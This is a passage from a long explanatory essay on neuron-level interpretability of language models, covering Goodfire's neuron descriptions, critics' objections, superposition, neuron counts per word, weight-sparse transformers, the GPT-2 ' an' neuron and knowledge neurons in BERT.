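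Tigges and colleagues next asked what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Two passages on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if similar neurons drive the neuron and use its output in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

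Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it in ordinary language. The researchers tested these descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. This contrast is fairly easy, because a description that said only "Texas" would separate passages about Texan law from random passages very well, even if the neuron responded only to the law.

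The simulation test is harder than detection, and it checks whether the description captures the information that the rest of the model uses from the neuron. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in passages where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers then replaced the real values with the predicted ones. This reversed 73% of the recoverable increase in loss from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be recovered, the description would recover about 0.006. The test covers only strong activations, and the description leaves 27% of the recoverable effect unexplained.

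A model also used the agents' descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do if the descriptions fitted only the examples the agents had seen.

Some of this clarity may come from the router. A neuron in an expert that received only medical text would look like a specialist in medicine, even if it would also respond to other text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is.

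Support has also come from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did the research for *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had done the most to establish learned features. They looked at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what activates it, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different parts of a model.

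### Objections

Cammarata's essay had a large audience for a technical work of 26,000 words. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the head of OpenAI was particularly interested in Cammarata's research while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Some researchers were less impressed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises objections from three of them that appeared in MIT Technology Review.

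Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The companion paper, published three weeks later, partly answers the first criticism by reporting experiments with definite results. The second criticism is still reasonable. Arora and colleagues had already shown that researchers could find small circuits of neurons, but they still had hundreds of neurons to interpret. Better descriptions of each neuron would help, but researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

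Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His estimate and the 90% figure measure different things. Someone can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing what determines the model's words about the ship. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

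Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) presented his disagreement as a split in the field, which seems to overstate his remark.

Another argument concerns the text on which researchers test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) starts from the premise that we study models because they sometimes behave in unexpected and harmful ways. A useful explanation predicts what a model will do in new situations, and it should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. On ordinary text, a neuron described as "Texas" will often be active when the prompt mentions Texas, so the description may add little.

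The post therefore proposes tests on less ordinary text, including gibberish, the strange tokens known to make models misbehave, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also suggests giving the model a new pattern to learn from the prompt alone, such as a series of observations from a randomly generated process. Neurons might respond to these inputs in ways nobody saw in ordinary text. This does not count against the results for "Austin", an ordinary answer to an ordinary question. But the words people most want to explain are often ones a model should not have written, and a description based on everyday text may be least reliable for those words.

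### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

On superposition, Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between Cammarata and supporters of learned features. In a typical well-trained model that uses all its capacity, Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons.

One reason is that directions have to overlap much more in the stream than among a single layer's neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers all read from and write to a stream of 4,096 numbers per position, so they cannot each have their own perpendicular direction. A single layer has 14,336 neurons, more than three times the number of entries in the stream.

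Linsefors also argues that superposition in both the stream and the neurons would create too much noise. Overlap in the stream adds small errors to every neuron's input, but a neuron that stays near zero unless its input is strong can remove them. If the neurons also mixed unrelated concepts, they would add errors of their own, and the network would have to use some of its capacity to correct them. Linsefors doubts that mixing concepts in neurons would be worth that capacity.

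The last reason is that the weight decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. If the neurons stored many more concepts than there were neurons, a method that looks for separate pieces of computation should have found more pieces than neurons. This is suggestive, but they decomposed one small model, and the decomposition did not reproduce it perfectly.

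Even if Linsefors is right, neurons might still be hard to read. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest is that the concepts' directions lie between the neurons' axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents Texas as (0.71, 0.71) and Japan as (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, and there are no more concepts than neurons. But both neurons are active for both Texas and Japan.

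Something like this may happen in AlexNet, an image model from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that its neurons gave worse explanations than its principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. There are never more principal components than neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason they did worse. AlexNet is old and processes images, and Cammarata's results suggest that newer designs are easier to interpret. But the finding means that evidence against superposition isn't necessarily evidence that neurons are the right units.

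Superposition in the stream would also make it harder to trace causes from neuron to neuron. Two unrelated directions in a stream of 4,096 entries typically have a dot product of about 1/64, not zero, so the weights faintly connect almost any early neuron to almost any later one. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study such interference weights, which connect parts of a model in ways that don't help its behaviour or even harm it. They note that large weights can join components that are never active together in ordinary text, so a diagram drawn from the weights alone would suggest causes that never operate. Scores like RelP's reduce the problem by multiplying each connection by the neuron's activation on the prompt.

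### Whether a readable neuron is a known cause

Most descriptions of neurons state when a neuron is active, but whether it causes a word depends on what it adds to the stream and on whether the rest of the model needed that addition. One of the three neurons in the group for saying "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'". It may well have helped to produce the answer, but no one could have guessed that from its description. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, although its description doesn't include the name.

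A neuron can have a clear description without being a cause. The "state" group in the Dallas circuit contained neurons with descriptions such as "statehood" and high attribution scores. But when the researchers steered each of the six groups, this was the only one that did not change the model's most likely answer. Other neurons may have supplied the same information, or steering the group may have reduced the lead of "Austin" without eliminating it. In either case, someone relying on the descriptions would have counted the concept of a state among the causes of "Austin", but the experiment does not support calling it a but-for cause.

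A neuron can also cause a model's words without having a role that anyone can summarise. Many neurons in the Gemma-2-2B study had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing common words, rather than representing recognisable concepts. A neuron that lowers the logit of "the" can determine which word comes next, though the passages that activate it might look random.

Polysemanticity matters less for explaining a single word than for describing a neuron in general. A neuron that responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes is hard to label, but on a prompt about Denver it is usually clear which of the two is relevant. Shone and Dunlap's low figure for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts *at once* is therefore more encouraging here than any estimate of how many neurons represent only one concept. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing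 many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them, but removing any one of them would usually have left the word the same.

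## How many neurons one word depends on

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. It computes an activation for every neuron at each token position, so a 100-token prompt produces about 45.9 million activations before the model writes a word. About 44.5 million of these could affect that word, because attention heads in later layers can carry a neuron's effects from earlier positions to the final one. The rest are the last layer's activations at the 99 earlier positions, which can't affect the word because no attention block comes after them.

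Small models of 2026 have about as many neurons. Google's Gemma 4 E4B is the second smallest of the five models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *Enemray* (2026), which describes a version of it for speakers of Hassaniya Arabic, lists 42 layers with 10,240 neurons each, or about 430,000 in total. Very large models have far more. The dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give about 72 million neurons for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but the model uses only 1.3 million of them for any given token.

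The rest are idle because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, like the model Goodfire studied, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 384 experts with 3,072 neurons each, and a shared expert of the same size. In the standard design, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains, the router scores each expert using the token's vector. The model runs only the highest-scoring experts (six in this case) and weights their outputs by score. Including the shared expert, each token uses 7 × 3,072 = 21,504 neurons per layer, and the other 1.16 million are unused.

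| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all | Neurons that run at each token | Activations for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 10,240 | 430,080 | 430,080 | 43 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 458,752 | 46 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 1,182,720 | 72,145,920 | 1,311,744 | 131 million |

At each position, 98% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's neurons are in experts that the router didn't pick. Ablating them cannot change the word, so the search can skip them. But the router's choice is also one of the word's causes. Ablating an early neuron may make a router in a later layer pick a different expert, and the new word may then depend on neurons that had no activation in the original run.

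### How many neurons a model can do without

Many of the neurons that do run contribute very little. The ablation test by Tigges and colleagues raised loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai used the same method to measure how many neurons other models need to keep the rise in loss within that limit. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning every neuron runs at every token.

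In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew from about 37,000 to 1.33 million, so the number needed at each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
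|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every model family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Factors other than size also matter, since the smallest dense Granite model needed more neurons than an OLMo model over three times its size. The larger of two mixture-of-experts Granite models also needed more neurons than the smaller one, mainly because it has more layers.

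The falling share agrees with *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025), which also found that larger models can do without a larger fraction of their activations. The rising number is harder to interpret because the budget is a percentage of the model's loss. A small model's loss of 3.0 is allowed to rise by 0.087, while a large model's loss of 2.0 is allowed to rise by only 0.058. Larger models usually have lower losses, so the test is stricter for them, which may explain some of the increase in the number.

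Fewer neurons could also meet the same target if they were chosen better. inneratom-ai ranked neurons by activation strength, but a neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector and on whether anything later in the model uses its output, so a weakly active neuron can have a larger effect than a strongly active one.

The figure for a single model can vary a lot with the counting rule. In Goodfire's model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues kept about 18% of the active neurons, including the whole shared expert. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared expert's neurons along with all the others, 12% were enough, so keeping the whole shared expert had included some neurons that weren't needed. The 12% figure is well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model, but in Goodfire's model the router had already excluded most of the neurons before the count.

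### Why two hundred can be enough

Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for the choice between "are" and "is" in Llama 3.1 8B. The Granite model of about the same size (8 billion parameters) needs 170,000 at each token. The real gap is even wider, because the 200 cover the whole prompt, with a neuron counted separately at each token position, while the 170,000 are for one position.

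The gap exists mainly because the experiments measured different things. Arora and colleagues measured the logit margin between two forms of one verb, while inneratom-ai measured the loss over ordinary text. In ordinary text, any plausible continuation may be the next token, so the model has to keep its whole range of predictions nearly intact.

A toy model shows how both results can be true of the same network. Suppose a model has 5,010 neurons and four possible next tokens, "are", "is", "and" and "the", and the prompt is "The parents". With every neuron at its average activation, "the" has the highest logit because it is a common word. Ten neurons respond to the plural subject, and together they raise the logit of "are" by 2 and lower that of "is" by 2. The other 5,000 respond to the rest of the context, including signs that a verb would fit here. Each has a tiny effect, but together they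 raise both "are" and "is" by 2, raise "and" by 1 and lower "the" by 5.

| Neurons working normally | "are" | "is" | "and" | "the" | Margin of "are" over "is" | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,010 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 93% |
| Only the ten for the plural | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 26% |
| Only the other 5,000 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4% |

The ten plural neurons reproduce the whole margin between "are" and "is", and the margin disappears without them. They therefore have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which makes them a perfect circuit. But when only these ten work normally, the model's most likely word is "the", with a probability of 70%. If the other 5,000 neurons all have equal effects, at least 715 of them must also work normally for "are" to become the most likely word again, and about 3,400 for its probability to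 return to 90%.

Ten neurons explain why the model wrote "are" rather than "is", but explaining why it wrote "are" rather than "the" takes hundreds more. Before counting the neurons that "are" depends on, a researcher must decide which alternatives matter and how much of the word's original probability must be preserved.

The replacement value also contributes to the gap. inneratom-ai used zeros, which may require keeping many neurons whose activations are close to their averages, only to keep the model in its normal range. Mean ablation would probably require fewer neurons.

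The length of a list sometimes depends mostly on the threshold for including a neuron. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues would have listed more than 257 neurons if they had set the threshold below 0.5% of the combined logits. The 257 scores add up to at least 128% of those logits because they overlap. For example, the score of a Texas neuron includes its effect on "Austin" through a neuron that promotes capitals, and the second neuron's score includes the same effect. Adding up such scores therefore doesn't show how much of the answer a list explains.

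Making a model perform a task can take even fewer units. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues typically needed to change only 1 to 64 numbers in the outputs of attention heads to make a model do something such as name a country's capital. They searched for the most effective combination and adjusted the strength of each change, so the result shows how few changes can control a model but not how many units it uses without intervention.

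### Training models with fewer connections

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get smaller circuits by removing most of these connections while training small transformers on Python code. A neuron that can write to only a few entries of the stream can't easily spread a concept over many of them. After each training step, the team kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left.

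The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two tokens, for example whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was held at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

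The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Only two of the nodes are MLP neurons, because Gao and colleagues also count each attention channel and each entry of the stream that a neuron reads or writes. The first neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. The second is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. A later attention head uses the first neuron's activity to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's sign to the place where the string has to end.

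Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a second checks whether the average is high enough for a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a very long nested list with too few brackets, because the list's length would dilute the average. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the circuit than its small size, because it held for new inputs with nothing ablated.

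Like the 200 neurons for verb agreement, these circuits explain only a choice between two tokens, so they don't show that a sparse model could write Python with a dozen nodes. In the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

Making more of a model's weights zero, with the total number fixed, gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. Even if the method could handle larger models, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour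 to be extremely large.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using small networks called bridges to translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar experiment with colons in Python had a weaker effect. Both cases are simple, but the approach could eventually help explain models that people use.

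Two 2026 papers extend the idea in different directions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, and reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in dense models. This makes the explanations finer but doesn't reduce the computing power the models need. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) reduces it by shrinking each expert in a mixture-of-experts model to a single neuron and running a tiny fraction of the neurons at each token. Schug also removes the nonlinear function that experts usually apply, and reports gains in both interpretability and computational efficiency. The designers of such a model decide in advance how many neurons can run at each token.

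Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already benefit from the same effect. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the difference grows as the router becomes more selective. Some of this difference may come from how the router sorts tokens, as inneratom-ai found in two other models. That matters little for explaining one word, because the neuron never receives the tokens that would have made it look polysemantic. But the explanation then has to include why the router chose that expert.

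### What large numbers rule out

Testing every pair of neurons in a large model is impractical. Suppose a computer can run Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 times a second on a short prompt. Ablating each of the 458,752 neurons at the final position, one at a time, would take less than eight minutes. Ablating every pair of them would take more than three years, and ablating every pair of neuron activations across a 100-token prompt would take about 33,000 years. Overdetermination requires testing pairs, so researchers have to use attribution scores to choose which ones to test, and they may miss causes whose scores are too low.

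A complete list would be too long for anyone to read. At one minute per neuron, a person working full-time would take more than two years to read descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token. An AI system could read the descriptions much faster, but a person would still need a summary of what it found.

However, a word's causes can be few enough to name even in a model with many neurons. In the toy model, the same ten neurons would account for "are" over "is" if there were five million others instead of 5,000, as long as the others still affected both verbs equally. Neither a model's size nor its loss over a whole body of text shows how the effects on a particular margin are distributed.

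The number of neurons needed for Gemma 3's predictions as a whole grows from 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. These totals don't show whether the circuit for one contrast also grows with the model. Researchers could find out by tracing the choice between "are" and "is" in every size of Gemma 3. If about 200 neurons were enough each time, the circuit would be no harder to interpret in a large model than in a small one. If the circuit grew twentyfold, as the totals do, it would go from 200 neurons in the smallest model to 4,000 in the largest.

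## Single neurons tied to particular words

Even when a word depends on hundreds of neurons, one of them may affect it much more than any other. Researchers have looked for neurons like this that affect an English article, facts such as the capital of Ireland, and the name "John".

### The " an" neuron

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, asked how a model that writes one token at a time chooses between "a" and "an" when the right choice depends on a word it hasn't written yet. They first needed a prompt that the model would continue with " an" (the space is part of the token), which was surprisingly hard to find. They gave up on the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and moved to GPT-2 Large. Their final prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%.

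When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model preferred " a". They then ran the lemon prompt again while copying in activations from the apple prompt, first for whole layers and then for single neurons. If the margin is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the effect of each patch is

recovery = (margin after patching − lemon margin) / (apple margin − lemon margin)

Patching the whole MLP block in layer 31 gave a recovery of 49%. Patching only neuron 892 in that layer gave 50%, so the layer's other neurons together contributed nothing useful.

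A recovery of 50% doesn't determine which word the model would write after the patch. If the margin were 2 on the apple prompt and −2 on the lemon prompt, the patch would produce a tie. If the lemon margin were −3 instead, the patched margin would be −0.5 and the model would still write " a". Miller and Neo report only patching into the lemon run, and not ablating the neuron in the apple run, which would have tested whether " an" depended on it there.

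The neuron's weights suggest that it changes the margin by more or less adding " an" to the stream, rather than by lowering " a" or activating a later neuron that raises " an". The dot product of its output vector with the vector for " an" is far higher than with the vectors for tokens such as " any" and " had". Its match with " an" is also far stronger than any other neuron's, although some others match the token fairly well. The output vector also matches "an", " An" and "An".

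To see whether the neuron mattered outside the fruit prompts, Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The model's top prediction was " an" more often when the neuron was more active, and always at the highest activations. But " an" occurred 12,000 times in this text and was the top prediction only 1,500 times, so the model missed at least 10,500 occurrences. Miller and Neo suggest that smaller models often default to " a" because it is more common.

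They then searched the vocabulary for other neurons that match a single token. The first they found, a neuron for " though", also promoted " however". A stricter search required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match. In the five most exclusive pairs, including one for "i", the neuron's activation strongly predicted the token. These are the best pairs in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so they don't show that most words have their own neuron.

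The " an" neuron also leaves the original question mostly unanswered. Patching suggested that attention in layer 26 brings information about "apple" to the end of the prompt. A brief further check did not identify any single layer as the source of the neuron's activation. The neuron explains how " an" gets its high score at the end, but the model must already have information about the coming vowel when it activates it.

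### Neurons for facts

Grammar gives a model many hints about where an article belongs, but a fact has to come from what the model learned in training. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that small groups of neurons express particular facts. They studied BERT, an older transformer that fills in a blank instead of continuing a text. A prompt for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland might be "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They scored each of the 36,864 neurons in BERT's base version at the position of the blank.

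The first stage of the method uses integrated gradients to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer to a prompt, raising the neuron's activation from zero in 20 steps. It keeps the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the top one. Some of these would be responding to the wording of the prompt, so the second stage repeats the procedure with other wordings of the same fact, about nine on average, and keeps only the neurons found for most of the prompts.

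This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, or about one in 9,000. The researchers partly chose that number themselves. They began by requiring a neuron to appear for 70% of the prompts, then raised or lowered this percentage until the average was between two and five.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers zeroed a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation, the probability fell by only 1.5%. The scores therefore found neurons with real effects, which activation alone did not. Still, a 29% fall would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 60% to 43%, so it might well remain the top answer.

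Facts about different relations, such as a country's capital and a person's birthplace, shared almost no neurons, while two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 on average. Some of the neurons for Dublin may therefore help BERT predict capitals in general, and those would not explain why it chose Dublin over another capital.

Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on sentences from the web. The average was 0.485 in sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 in sentences that mentioned only the subject, with a random word blanked out. This large difference could mean that the neurons respond to the fact, or that they are active whenever "Dublin" would fit the blank.

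Separating these explanations requires sentences in which "Dublin" is the missing word for some other reason. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) notes that prompts built from templates rarely include the target word outside the role under study. Dai and colleagues give a few helpful examples. The two neurons for Dublin were most active in sentences that called it Ireland's capital, and much less active in one that called it the country's most iconic destination. Because Dai and colleagues chose the extremes, these examples don't show how well the neurons separate the two kinds of sentence in general.

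### Word patterns instead of facts

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. Their main test used sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The search traced the choice of word to just two BERT neurons, one for singular nouns and one for plural. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. The neurons were in the top layers of the model, as the neurons for facts had been. One might have expected a different result for grammar if the method finds neurons that store facts.

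Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words such as "both" and "several", which had not been used to find it, and raised the probability of most singular ones. So the neuron had a fairly general connection with plurals. But setting it to zero also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns, though it is grammatical before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons encode patterns of words occurring together, which they call "token expression patterns", rather than knowledge.

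They found further evidence in ROME, a related technique that edits the weights of an MLP block. ROME can make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, but when a sentence about capitals started with "Ottawa", the edited model still connected Ottawa with Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain, whereas someone who had changed their mind about who treats teeth would give the same answer to both.

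Whether these patterns count as knowledge matters little for finding what caused a word. A neuron that links "capital" and "Ireland" to "Dublin" can cause the model to write "Dublin" even if it encodes only a habit of wording. Niu and colleagues' other result is more relevant because it concerns the word the model chooses. Editing the neurons they had found for grammar reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of sentences. They also cite tests of knowledge neurons in larger models, where edits produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

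In the grammar test, an edit succeeded if the model came to prefer the wrong one of two words, while an edit to a fact succeeded only if the model gave one particular new answer. Both results still show that a neuron can clearly affect a word's probability yet seldom determine whether the model writes it.

### Whether descriptions identify causes

Miller and Neo started from a word and looked for its neuron. One can also start from the neurons, describe each in ordinary language, and use each description to predict which words that neuron affects. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* proposed having GPT-4 write and score such descriptions, and covered about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

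In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of these descriptions in two ways. They first checked whether the descriptions matched when the neurons were active, using 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Only 64% of the sentences that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the sentences that activated a neuron fitted its description. For example, one neuron described as responding to days of the week was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

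Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could still score well. Each description was scored on ten passages, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4 would correctly predict its activations on the five top passages. The mistake would show only if one of the five random passages mentioned 2001, which is very unlikely.

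The second test was causal. If certain neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model write "2001". Huang and colleagues tried swaps like this for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations, including a task in which the model names capitals. They ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, then swapped larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking. On most tasks, with the exception of numbers, these groups did no better than random ones.

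Some groups of neurons did have strong effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activation best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So part of the problem was that the descriptions failed to pick out the neurons with the strongest effects. But Huang and colleagues still had to swap hundreds of neurons at a time, and they found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the right way.

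This test was demanding for a single neuron because the swapped value had to produce a specific new answer. A neuron that helps to produce all capitals would fail it. The "say a capital" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would probably fail too, although Arora and colleagues found that changing its activation alone could replace a capital with the name of a state. A neuron can therefore fail the test and still affect the word.

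Later descriptions are better, though it is hard to tell by how much. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to describe every neuron in the question-answering version of Llama 3.1 8B. By automated measures, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy for descriptions by AI agents, but they tested against random text, which is easier than the test Huang and colleagues had used. Huang and colleagues had looked for sentences that would expose a description's mistakes, and they counted any positive activation, however weak.

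Tigges and colleagues also came closer to a causal test by running the model with activations predicted from the descriptions. The 73% recovery in that test is much stronger evidence than any for GPT-4's descriptions. It doesn't show whether someone could use a description to choose a neuron and turn one particular answer into another.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Even a good description of when a neuron is active may leave out the word it promotes. Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which promotes "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The description by Choi and colleagues doesn't mention the name. One likely reason is that the neuron has to promote "John" before the name appears, so the text up to that point may be about passwords or the Bible without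 containing the name.

Someone who looked only at the passages that activate this neuron would probably call it polysemantic, since software and scripture have little in common, but its output is easier to describe. A neuron has one output vector, so apart from size and sign it adds the same thing to the stream every time. If two unrelated subjects activate it, the same addition may be useful for both, as "John" is here. Or the vector may promote two unrelated concepts at once, so that each subject brings in an unwanted concept along with the right one. Only the second case would make it unclear what the neuron had contributed to a word.

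Shone and Dunlap found this second case in about 1% or fewer of the contributions they sampled. Some neurons, such as the "John" neuron, still respond to more than one subject, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one. It also depends on which concepts one counts as unrelated. Even so, it considerably weakens the usual objection to neurons, which is based on the variety of text that activates them.

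This reading depends on the sign of the activation. Whenever the "John" neuron's gate is open, its activation is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of its output vector. If the output vector's dot product with "John" is −0.5, an activation of −4 raises the logit for "John" by 2, even though the negative dot product alone would suggest that the neuron suppresses the name.

For a neuron in an early layer, a direct comparison between the output vector and the tokens' vectors can be misleading, because later layers may transform what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap therefore used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced a few months earlier. It estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the stream after the last layer. As *Short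 Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) sets out, the calculation uses the matrix

J(i) = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream after layer i at position t)

where the average covers many prompts and every position t′ from t onwards. To read a vector v from layer i, one multiplies it by J(i), rescales the result and takes its dot product with each token's vector. If a neuron in layer 5 writes a direction that has no overlap with "John", but later neurons usually respond to that direction by promoting "John", the direct comparison gives zero and the J-lens still finds the name.

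Because J(i) is an average, the lens describes what a vector usually does. On a particular prompt, the later neurons that normally promote "John" might be inactive. The method also treats the effect as proportional to the size of the change, which is only approximately true. Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If an output vector means the same thing throughout the model, adding it a few layers later should have a similar effect. They found similar effects across most layers.

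### Why removing one neuron rarely removes a fact

The "John" neuron clearly contributes to the right answer in both cases, but the model might still answer correctly without it. When Shone and Dunlap traced how models recall facts, they found that the information reaches the answer by several paths, and that they usually had to change many neurons before the model made a mistake.

Simple addition may explain much of this. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the margin of "John" over "Luke", and the rest of the model subtracts 2.0, so that "John" leads by 3.0. Removing any one of the ten leaves a margin of 2.5, and a researcher would have to remove seven before the model wrote "Luke". Each neuron is therefore a cause of the margin without being a but-for cause of the word. The researcher may have to remove more than seven if other components make up for the missing neurons.

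This makes Dai and colleagues' results less surprising. They set up their search to stop at about four neurons per fact. If a fact usually depends on more neurons than that, we would expect suppressing those four to lower the probability of the right answer without reliably changing the model's answer.

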